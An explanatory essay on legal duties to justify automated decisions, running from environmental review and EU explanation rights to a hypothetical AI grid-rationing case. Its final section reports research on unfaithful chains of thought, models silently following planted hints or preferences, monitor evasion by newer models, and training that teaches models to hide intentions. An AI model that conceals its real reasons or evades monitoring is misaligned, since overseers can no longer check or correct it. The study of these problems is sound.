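Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to justify major decisions. Before an agency takes "major Federal actions" that significantly affect the human environment, it must write a detailed statement that describes the expected effects and compares alternatives. The public comments on a draft, and opponents can challenge the result in court. The agency may still choose a harmful option if it has studied the harm properly.

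The words "major" and "significantly" are vague, so agencies sort actions into levels. They exempt categories of action that normally do little damage, write a shorter environmental assessment when they are unsure, and prepare a full impact statement only when they expect significant effects. *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees the process, estimates that about 99 per cent of reviews end without a full statement.

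The environmental impact statements for the remaining 1 per cent can be very long. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2017)* (2019) examined 631 actions, and the Council has put the average statement at more than 600 pages without appendices. A few very long statements raise that average. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, gives a median of 490 pages in the peak year of 2016 and 312 in 2019.

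In its 2025 report on timelines, the Council found that the median time from the first official notice to completion was 3.6 years for statements completed in 2019 and 2.2 years for those completed in 2024. Of the 1,903 statements since 2010, fifteen took between 13 and 14 years. In 2023 Congress limited statements to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for extraordinarily complex ones, and assessments to one year and 75 pages. Appendices don't count towards the page limits, so agencies can shorten a statement by moving material into them. The Council thought it too early to say whether the deadline had worked, but 41 per cent of the statements completed in 2024 had met the two-year limit.

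Critics of NEPA say it delays projects the country needs, including clean ones such as power lines for wind farms, and that agencies pad their statements because they fear lawsuits. The timelines are consistent with that but don't prove it. A project can stall during its review because it lost funding or its sponsor changed the plan, and the Council did not separate these causes. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay.

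The reason to think the statements improve decisions is that agencies must compare alternatives before committing to one. James Watkins, energy secretary under the first President Bush, told Congress in 1992 that the process had kept his department from being rushed into the wrong reactor technology. That is one official's testimony, and no one can observe what agencies would have decided without the law. R Street found some indirect evidence about thoroughness. Agencies that took longer over their documents tended to do better in court, while agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face a lawsuit. But logging on public land may attract lawsuits no matter how carefully the Forest Service writes its documents.

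The Supreme Court relaxed the duty in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had written more than 3,600 pages about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah, but a lower court found the study inadequate because it included too little about the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, telling judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail a statement needs and holding that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects. The ruling should allow shorter statements. A similar rule for AI would let the grid operator defend its ration without mentioning a Dessan water company whose own system shuts down the pumps whenever power is short.

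### How much anyone would have to read

If a powerful AI makes one million decisions a day and the trigger catches 0.01 per cent of them, the operator would have to publish 100 justifications a day. At 20 pages each, that is 2,000 pages, which would take about 67 hours to read at two minutes a page. A regulator would need about twelve people on 40-hour weeks just to read them. Checking them would take much longer, since a single forecast could take days to check.

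By comparison, the 1,903 impact statements come to about 127 a year for the whole federal government. The AI operator would pass that number on its second day. If each justification was as long as the average impact statement, one day's justifications would take 2,000 hours to read.

A trigger ten times narrower would produce ten justifications a day, which one person could read in under seven hours. But ninety decisions a day that previously counted as major would no longer require justification, though nothing about them would have changed. The daily number could also be far from the average. In mild weather the rationing system might trigger no justifications for weeks, and then a cold night could trigger thousands when the operator's staff have the least time to write them.

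### Splitting and adding up

Any numerical threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. Suppose the law requires a justification for every decision that affects more than 10,000 people, and the operator wants to cut the power to a Dessan town of 50,000. If it issues ten orders for neighbourhoods of 5,000 instead of one for the whole town, it doesn't have to justify any of them, even though the same people lose power. This can happen without any intent to evade the law, because a system that switches substations one at a time would split the decision anyway.

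Small decisions can also add up over time. If the system cuts a village's power supply by 1 per cent every day, no single cut looks major, but after sixty days the village has lost 45 per cent of its power.

An aggregation rule would count related decisions as one. The ten neighbourhood orders share a goal, cause and date, so the law could treat them as one decision affecting 50,000 people. The rule needs a time window, or the operator could avoid it by issuing one order a week. It must add up the harm to each person as well as the number of people. If the same 5,000 people lose power on ten separate days, a headcount stays at 5,000, well below the threshold. A headcount would also miss the village, because it ignores how much each person is harmed.

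Deciding which decisions are related is harder. Under a narrow definition, the operator can restart the count by changing a detail, while under a broad one, every switch on the grid is part of the same decision. Environmental law has struggled with this problem for decades. Federal rules long barred agencies from splitting an action into small parts to avoid a full environmental impact statement, and required them to consider its cumulative effects alongside those of other projects. The first Trump administration removed the analysis of cumulative effects in 2020, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and the second Trump administration then withdrew the Council's regulations altogether. A rule for grouping AI decisions would be just as vulnerable to political change unless the legislature wrote it into the statute.

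Random checks could help enforce such a rule by exposing operators that habitually split decisions, but they would probably miss a single important case. A regulator might draw 100 of the day's million decisions at random and demand a full justification for each. If an operator split one decision into ten orders, the regulator would have about a one in a thousand chance of drawing any of them. If the operator split a thousand decisions a day into ten orders each, the regulator would draw an average of one of those orders a day.

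The other remedy is to justify the policy instead of each act, as Lazar's preference for explaining whole systems suggests. American agencies do something similar when they write one broad statement for a programme and shorter ones for the projects under it. The grid operator would publish one defence of its goal of protecting output, and would have to justify a ration separately only if it departed from the policy or did exceptional harm. This would replace most of the 100 daily documents. The operator would also gain little by splitting a decision into ten neighbourhood orders, because all ten would apply the same policy.

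The duty to justify a policy should cover its forecast effects in a bad year, because a policy can look harmless until people see what it does. Few Dessans would have objected to "minimise lost output" before they knew that it could take 60 per cent of their power. An engineer who retrains a model may also change its policy, and with it thousands of later decisions, without anyone announcing a new one. Colorado's law contains a usable test for such changes. It requires developers to notify the businesses that use their systems of any "material update", meaning one likely to affect outputs or performance in a way that matters for the intended use. The grid operator could owe the public a new justification after each such update. The family with the ventilator would still not know whether the operator had applied the policy correctly to their house, so the law would still need to require justification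 of individual decisions that cause severe or irreversible harm, however few people they affect.

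## What a justification must contain

The law has to specify what a justification must contain once a decision triggers the duty to give one. Public officials had to give reasons for their decisions long before computers, and courts have developed fairly detailed standards for those reasons.

### Reasons that officials owe

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, requires the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. According to the EU courts, this statement of reasons must show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the people affected to see why it acted and for a court to review the decision. It doesn't have to discuss every fact or legal point. A general rule needs only a short account of the situation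 and the aims, while a decision against a particular person usually needs more. If an EU body ran the rationing system, it could probably defend the goal of protecting output in a few paragraphs, but it would have to give Dessa a more specific account of the ration.

American courts also judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, and ignore better ones that its lawyers think of later. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought shares in it while they were reorganising it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission relied on principles that it said courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not justify the refusal, and it would not consider whether some other policy could. The Commission then refused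 again, this time on policy grounds, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

The treaty argument for Dessa's ration would fail this test because the system never used the treaty. Under a similar rule for AI, the operator would have to record its reasons before the switches moved.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court rejected the traffic safety agency's decision to drop a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had dropped it mainly because carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Court held that this might be a reason to stop accepting the belts, but the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. By the same reasoning, a grid operator should have to explain why it rejected an equal cut of 15 per cent.

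These duties bind public bodies, and they assume that an official has weighed reasons for and against a decision. They do not cover a private bank, whose scoring model produces a number without reasons. Legislators have tried to fill this gap by giving people rights to an explanation.

### Rights to an explanation

Three EU laws contain such a right.

| Law | When the right applies | What the person may ask for |
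|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Automated decisions covered by Article 22 | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and likely consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

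The new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. Górski points out that its threshold for requiring an explanation is much lower than the GDPR's, because automated processing only has to be involved in the credit check. A bank therefore can't escape the duty by having an employee make the final decision. Borrowers may also give their own point of view and ask for a review. The directive is less clear about what the bank must tell them. Górski observes that the "logic" of a system could mean anything from the fact that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas.

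The date when Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply is less clear. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 86. The article belongs to a section on remedies, so a person who has lost a welfare payment could argue that it took effect on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. The agency could answer that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the Act's rules for those in Annex III start in December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until a court decides, the person can't count on the right before December 2027.

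Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive does. The GDPR right is unchanged. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments became law.

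The required content varies widely elsewhere. From January 2027, Californians will be able to ask why a business used an automated system on them, how the system processed their data to produce its output, and how the business used that output. Since 2021, Spain has required employers to disclose the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions to works councils, which can bargain over them on workers' behalf.

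An older American rule on credit is more concrete than most of these. A lender must give a rejected applicant the specific, main reasons for the decision, and saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Official guidance adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

### Ten euros a month

The most detailed ruling on the GDPR right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the check. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her anything more.

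In October 2019 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet because the agency had not enabled CK to understand how it arrived at her score. The agency had sent her the score and told her that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing further, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had already done enough.

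CK sued again, and a court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its explanation.

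The CJEU instead held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to obtain the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) summarizes the ruling as advice: "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". Under the ruling, it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

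An agency that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body, rather than the agency, weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. This is closed review, in which a court or other body examines secret material in place of the public. The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* calls this "in camera proceedings". Austrian law had normally refused access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU ruled out such blanket refusals.

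The judgment came more than five years after the order that CK was trying to enforce, and it left a tension between understanding an explanation and checking it. With the formula and the comparison scores, an expert could have tested whether Dun & Bradstreet's account was accurate. CK can follow a plain explanation more easily, but she has to trust that it is true. A law on public justification could require both a short text for everyone and a technical file for reviewers.

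### A score of 0.48

Telling CK how different data would have changed her result is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for a decision to change. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine whether such explanations can help someone overturn a decision.

Ines applies for a loan. The bank's model estimates a 0.48 probability that she will repay, and the bank lends only to people who score above 0.50, so it refuses. It tells her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been 2,000 euros higher.

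If Ines accepts that the refusal was correct, she now knows she can find extra work and apply again, which researchers call recourse. If she thinks the bank misjudged her, she needs evidence that it should have approved her as she is.

Freiesleben and colleagues define two senses in which the bank's decision could be correct. A decision is normatively correct if it matches whether Ines would in fact repay, which is what the bank wants to know. No one can observe that in advance, so the bank must rely on the facts in her application. Let x stand for those facts, p(x) for the true probability that someone with those facts repays, and τ for the bank's threshold, here 0.50. A decision is epistemically correct if the bank approves when p(x) > τ and refuses otherwise. The bank doesn't know p(x) either. It has only the model's estimate, 0.48, and the information on file, which may contain mistakes.

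Ines can therefore contest the refusal on normative grounds if she would repay, and on epistemic grounds if the true probability for someone like her is above 0.50. The counterfactual explanation doesn't show that either condition holds. She might object that two applicants whose incomes differ by only 2,000 euros should get the same answer. If so, the model is wrong about one of them, but that may be the applicant with the higher income, whom the bank should have refused as well.

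Freiesleben and colleagues use an artificial example to show that a counterfactual explanation can expose a fault in a model even when the decision it explains was correct. Every loan applicant has a mark between 0 and 1 that equals her true probability of repaying, so the bank should approve marks of 0.5 and above. A faulty model approves marks between 0.25 and 0.75 instead. It refuses an applicant with a mark of 0.20, and the counterfactual explanation is that it would have approved her at 0.26. Approving a mark of 0.26 would be a mistake, but refusing her was correct because her mark is below 0.5. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision only "somewhere contestable", which means that the model makes a wrong decision about somebody similar.

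Much the same result holds for two other popular methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one's outputs around a particular case, to show which facts pushed the score up or down. Anchors looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee the same decision in similar cases. If LIME shows that asking for a bigger loan improved an applicant's chances, she has good reason to suspect a fault. Under certain mathematical conditions, the model's probabilities must be wrong for her or someone similar, but its decisions about all of them could still be right. A conflict between Anchors and common sense can reveal a wrong decision, though again perhaps about someone else. All these results assume that the applicant's common sense is correct, which it may not be. For instance, a very high income sometimes goes with irregular work and a greater risk of default.

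Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict of this kind in a model trained on German credit records. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 and would have approved her for 1,382. They let this model overfit, and it classified only 68 per cent of test cases correctly. Since 70 per cent of the people in the data were good credit risks, a bank that approved everyone would have been right slightly more often. The example therefore doesn't show that the problem is common in good models. But their logical point doesn't depend on how often such faults occur, because even a good model gets some people wrong.

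### Evidence that could reverse the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose other evidence that Ines could use. It might show that equally good models give different results for her, that the bank recorded something incorrectly, or that it ignored a relevant fact.

Suppose the bank trains ten models on the same data, and they differ only in choices that nobody has a strong reason to make one way or the other, such as the random numbers that start the training. All ten are equally accurate across the bank's customers. Six would approve Ines and four would refuse her, including the one the bank used. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, four models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, six are wrong. So whatever the truth is, at least four of the ten are wrong, and a model picked at random from them has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about Ines. In general,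 this lower bound is the smaller of the two shares:

min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4

The 40 per cent figure is a lower bound on the risk of error when picking one of the ten models at random. It is not the chance that the bank's refusal was wrong, because the bank has already picked its model. Ten models are also a small sample, and another hundred might split differently. But the bank has no evidence that its model judges Ines better than the six that disagree with it, so she can reasonably ask why the one it happened to use should decide. Even if all ten models had refused her, making the lower bound zero, the refusal could still be wrong, because all ten could have learned the same error from the same data.

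A wrong record is easier to deal with. If the bank has Ines's income as 34,000 euros but her payslips show 36,500, the model would have approved her on the correct figure, and the bank could defend its refusal only by casting doubt on its own model. The counterfactual explanation helps here because it mentions income, which prompts her to check that figure. If the mistake were in her address, the explanation would still lead her to check her income.

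Finally, Ines might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, which the application form didn't ask about. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the bank should consider it. They offer a proof that using more evidence does not, on average, lead to more wrong decisions, provided that the probabilities are accurate. They state this for any threshold, but in the proof they count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals as equally bad, which suits only a threshold of 0.50. A bank that requires 0.90 considers defaults much worse than lost customers. Extra evidence could help it avoid expensive defaults but also lead it to refuse more people who would have repaid, and so to make more mistakes in total.

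They recommend telling people how much equally good models disagree about them, and letting them see the data held on them, test a limited number of alternative inputs, and submit new evidence. They say the GDPR arguably gives Europeans these rights already. They admit that this would be costly and might expose business secrets, but question whether a company that can't offer it should automate the decision at all.

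All of this judges a decision only against the decision-maker's own aims. Ines can argue that she meets the bank's threshold, but not that the threshold is unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave the question of fairness to other work. In the electricity case, Dessa could use their methods to show that the operator had overestimated demand, but not to argue that hospitals should matter more than output.

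### A defence of counterfactual explanations

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more hopeful, partly because they set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence that shows a serious possibility of error and should therefore trigger a review. On their definition, the second kind is enough to make a decision contestable. Counterfactual explanations also take little effort to produce, don't require examining the model's internals, and are easy for most people to understand.

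The problem with counterfactual explanations is that many can be true of the same decision. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white. An employer would much rather tell him the first explanation, but the second would immediately give him grounds to demand a review, even if race was not the main reason he was rejected. They borrow the term "explanation hacking" for selecting the true explanations that suit the decision-maker.

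Requiring every relevant counterfactual would mean a lot of testing. An applicant who is neither white nor a man might still have been rejected if she were white or if she were a man, and accepted only if she were both. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this discrimination. Three characteristics with one alternative each produce seven combinations to test, and ten produce 1,023.

Huang and Grote propose letting the affected person choose the questions. An applicant could submit a limited number of altered applications to the model, with help from the kind of case worker that Vredenburgh proposed. Without a limit, someone could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Huang and Grote accept that this makes counterfactual explanations less attractive than they first appear. They also admit that some errors are easier to find in other ways. For example, if a bank has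 an outdated debt figure for a mortgage applicant, it should show her the record.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, a single counterfactual explanation chosen by the bank is not enough, and people should be able to query the model themselves. For a decision that affects a whole country, the equivalent might be to let Dessa's government submit its own rationing plans and see what the system predicts for each. Unlike most loan applicants, Dessa has engineers who could use that access well.

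### Justification as a standard

Górski thinks that lenders rely too heavily on technical explanations, because researchers designed the methods mainly for developers. He describes studies in which lawyers saw texts with the fragments that had most influenced an AI system highlighted, and were unsure what to make of them. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally use. A bank that sends customers this kind of output has complied with the law on paper, but he calls the result a "regulatory fiction".

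Górski compares the lender with a judge. People expect a judgment to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired while the judge was thinking. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish between the context of discovery, or how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, or the grounds for accepting it. Górski wants lenders to give the grounds. He also notes that a Polish court is not bound by an expert's opinion and can't justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert decided the matter. Likewise, a bank should not be able to justify refusing a loan by pointing to a credit agency's score.

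The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in 2021 that an account of how an AI system works answers an engineer's question, while citizens want to know whether the decision is consistent with the rules their community accepts.

Ines might learn from a technical explanation that her income contributed minus 0.07 to her score, but she could do very little with that number. She might learn from a justification that her existing debts take 45 per cent of her income, that about half of past borrowers in that position defaulted, and that the bank's lending policy doesn't allow it to take that risk. She could then dispute the debt figure, ask whether those borrowers were like her, or object to the policy.

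European courts and regulators disagree on how much of this the law already requires. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court asked only for the weights a system uses across all cases, and that the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. The Berlin data protection authority has demanded a justification of the decision. Under EU guidelines, which are closer to Berlin's position, a company should say which kinds of data it uses and why they are relevant, how it builds a profile of a person and why that profile matters, and how it uses the profile in the decision.

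One risk of Górski's approach is that a well-argued justification may have nothing to do with how the decision was made, as with Dessa and the treaty. He suggests that language models could write the justifications, though he acknowledges that they sometimes present falsehoods as fact. Whether a model's own account of a decision is true is a separate problem. This is why it matters that the CJEU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, asks for the principles the company "actually applied". Górski doesn't reject this, since he wants the right to cover both technical explanation and legal justification.

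Huang and Grote use "justification" for a different question, whether anyone should use the model at all. Experts have to answer that for the whole population, by testing whether the model is reliable and measures the right thing. They mention a health system that used patients' costs as a measure of their medical needs. The two can diverge, so even an accurate prediction of costs can't justify a decision that should depend on need.

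### What the operator would have to tell Dessa

A justification of Dessa's ration would begin with the rule. The operator would say that the system minimised lost economic output, name the officials who chose that goal, and cite the agreement that gave them the authority to choose it. The operator would also have to defend the goal or cite a defence it had already published.

The evidence would include the forecasts of supply and demand, and estimates of how much output each country loses per gigawatt cut. Dessans should also be able to find out where those estimates came from. If the estimates left out unpaid care at home, or the cost of running hospitals on diesel, Dessa's losses would look smaller than they were.

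The rejected options might look like this, with invented figures and the assumption that heating is off for ten hours wherever it fails.

| Plan | Cut in Dessa | Cut in the other three | Lost output | People without heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss of output (chosen) | 6 GW (60%) | 3 GW (6%) | €70 million | 4 million |
| Dessa's cut capped at 30% | 3 GW (30%) | 6 GW (12%) | €85 million | 1 million |
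| Equal percentage cuts | 1.5 GW (15%) | 7.5 GW (15%) | €110 million | None |

The table lets readers work out what the operator's rule implies. Compared with the capped plan, the chosen plan saves 15 million euros and leaves three million more people without heating for ten hours, a loss of 30 million person-hours of heating. The chosen plan is better only if an hour of heating on a freezing day is worth less than 50 cents to a Dessan. Between 50 cents and 2.50 euros the capped plan is best, and above 2.50 euros the equal cut is best. The operator may never have thought about what an hour of heating is worth, but its rule valued that hour at zero. A counterfactual explanation such as "Dessa would have kept its heating if it had more industry" would be true but would reveal none of this.

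The operator would then have to say who loses under its plan, naming the districts without heating, the closed schools and the hospitals on generators. It would also say what it has arranged for people who depend on medical equipment, where those affected can object, and whether anyone can change the ration before the next evening. It should include the people who would have lost under the other plans, because an Arvian factory worker who would miss a day's wages under an equal cut also has an interest in the choice.

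Finally, the justification would have to state what the operator doesn't know. Suppose ten equally accurate forecasting models estimated the shortage at between 7 and 11 gigawatts, and the operator used one that estimated 9. The operator should publish the range and show whether the ration would have been different at either end. If the shortage turned out to be 7 gigawatts, 2 gigawatts of the cut would have been unnecessary, so the operator should say in advance which country would get that power back first.

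## Whether the published reasons are the real ones

The operator could publish all of this and still leave out what produced the ration. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. If a program is written to minimise lost output, an engineer can find that rule in the code and compare it with the published reasons. An engineer can't do this with a language model, an AI system that generates text, because it contains no such rule to look up.

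Suppose the four governments replace the old program with a language model. Each evening the model reads the forecasts, the treaties and the operator's correspondence, sets the cuts, and writes the reasons Dessans will see.

### Two outputs of one calculation

A language model generates text piece by piece, calculating each piece from all the text before it. It produces both the ration and the reasons for it this way. If someone asks why it cut Dessa's power, it generates an answer that fits the text so far, but the factors in that answer may not be the ones that determined the cut. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), such self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and asking for one may influence the decision itself. Operators will want to use them anyway because, as *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) notes, they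 are easy to obtain and often convincing.

A system can also behave correctly for a reason nobody intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. The false explanation that it was going to get the coin would have fitted everything it did in training.

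Many current models write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text before the answer. This is a more promising record than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use the text to reach its answer, though it doesn't have to. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two experiments from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that models picked answers because of superficial cues in the question and then wrote reasoning that rationalised them. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and the models could still reach the correct answer, so they didn't need at least some of that text.

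### Planted hints

The best-known experiment on this is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, multiple-choice questions containing one of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking explanation did not indicate honesty. In settings where reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards some outputs over others, increased the models' use of the hints, their chains of thought mentioned that use less than 2 per cent of the time.

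Young ran a similar experiment on twelve models that anyone can download. Each model first answered 498 questions without a hint. It then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, chosen at random. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another AI model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average it did in 69.7 per cent of cases, and the figure for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Larger models were not clearly better. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

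| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag listed this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

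The two lowest rates are for hints that work by social pressure. That is bad news for Dessa, because an email from an influential minister would put similar pressure on the rationing model.

These percentages depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here and 39 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. A different way of judging the same cases raised the overall average from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. A law requiring "90 per cent faithfulness" would therefore also need to specify the test.

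Young's most relevant result for public justification is the difference between the chain of thought and the final answer, which is what people usually see. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. Another possible explanation is that the instructions told the models to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced it. In either case, someone who reads only the final text can miss an influence that is plain in the chain of thought.

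Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary yes-or-no questions and reported that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time.

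### When the hint is in the files

A rationing model would get most of its information from files and databases. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested fifteen models under conditions closer to that. One scenario was a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model learned which side the user favoured either from the user's message or from emails, notes or other material that a software tool had fetched. Some versions stated the preference outright, and others only implied it.

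Gema and colleagues asked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is more demanding than asking whether it mentioned the preference at all. They calculated how often models followed it silently:

silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the user's preference and 40 per cent of those record the decision to do so, 30 per cent of all answers follow the preference without recording it. All fifteen models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool instead of a message, and when they had to infer it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference between tool and message. The method can't prove that the preference caused any particular answer, but the analysis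 included only cases in which the same model had taken no firm side without it.

### Less to read

A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. If a model is planning sabotage and the text contains the plan, a reader can catch it even when the text omits other influences on the model. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a reader can catch such plans from the chain of thought, and it appears to be lower in the newest models.

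OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI points out that the findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Better behaviour might explain some of the missing incriminating text, but not the successful evasions. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

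Other developers have reported similar trouble. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though its chain of thought was still legible. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman also report that Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any chain of thought. According to press reports that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning internally. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) their main fear was that other companies might follow and take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. A law requiring operators to publish the chain of thought could then give the public very little to read.

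### Rewarding acceptable reasons

Training can also teach a model to write misleading reasons, even if nobody at the operator intends any deception. Suppose the operator asks readers to rate each published justification and uses the ratings as a reward. The model drafts two justifications for cutting power to Dessa. One explains that Dessa has little industry, and readers give it two stars out of five. The other cites the treaty in which Dessa agreed to take the first cuts, and gets four. After thousands of such comparisons, the model learns to cite treaties. But readers rated only the text, so the model may still choose where to cut power the same way it did before.

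Something close to this has happened in experiments. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied training that penalised undesirable content in the chain of thought. According to Davies and Bearman, such penalties pressure a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour.

OpenAI therefore has a policy against directly grading chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL). *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. The same post admits that OpenAI broke this policy by accident. Using a new detection system, OpenAI found that automated graders had seen chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4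 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects harder to measure.

The AI safety group Redwood Research mostly agreed, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, that the damage was probably small. Its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the error had caused. The rest remained because training might have stopped a model from mentioning something rare and alarming, such as a wish for power, without affecting the general monitorability score. The reviewer added that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing chains of thought in 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models.

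Keeping the graders away from the chain of thought may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists another suspected cause of decline, which is that the same model produces both the chain of thought and the rewarded output. Habits learned in one can spread to the other. In the electricity case, the published justification is itself an output, so OpenAI's policy would not stop an operator from rewarding its model for popular justifications. A law could forbid that, but it would be harder to forbid the operator from choosing, among several finished models, the one whose reasons draw the fewest complaints. Repeated choices of this kind would have much the same effect as training.

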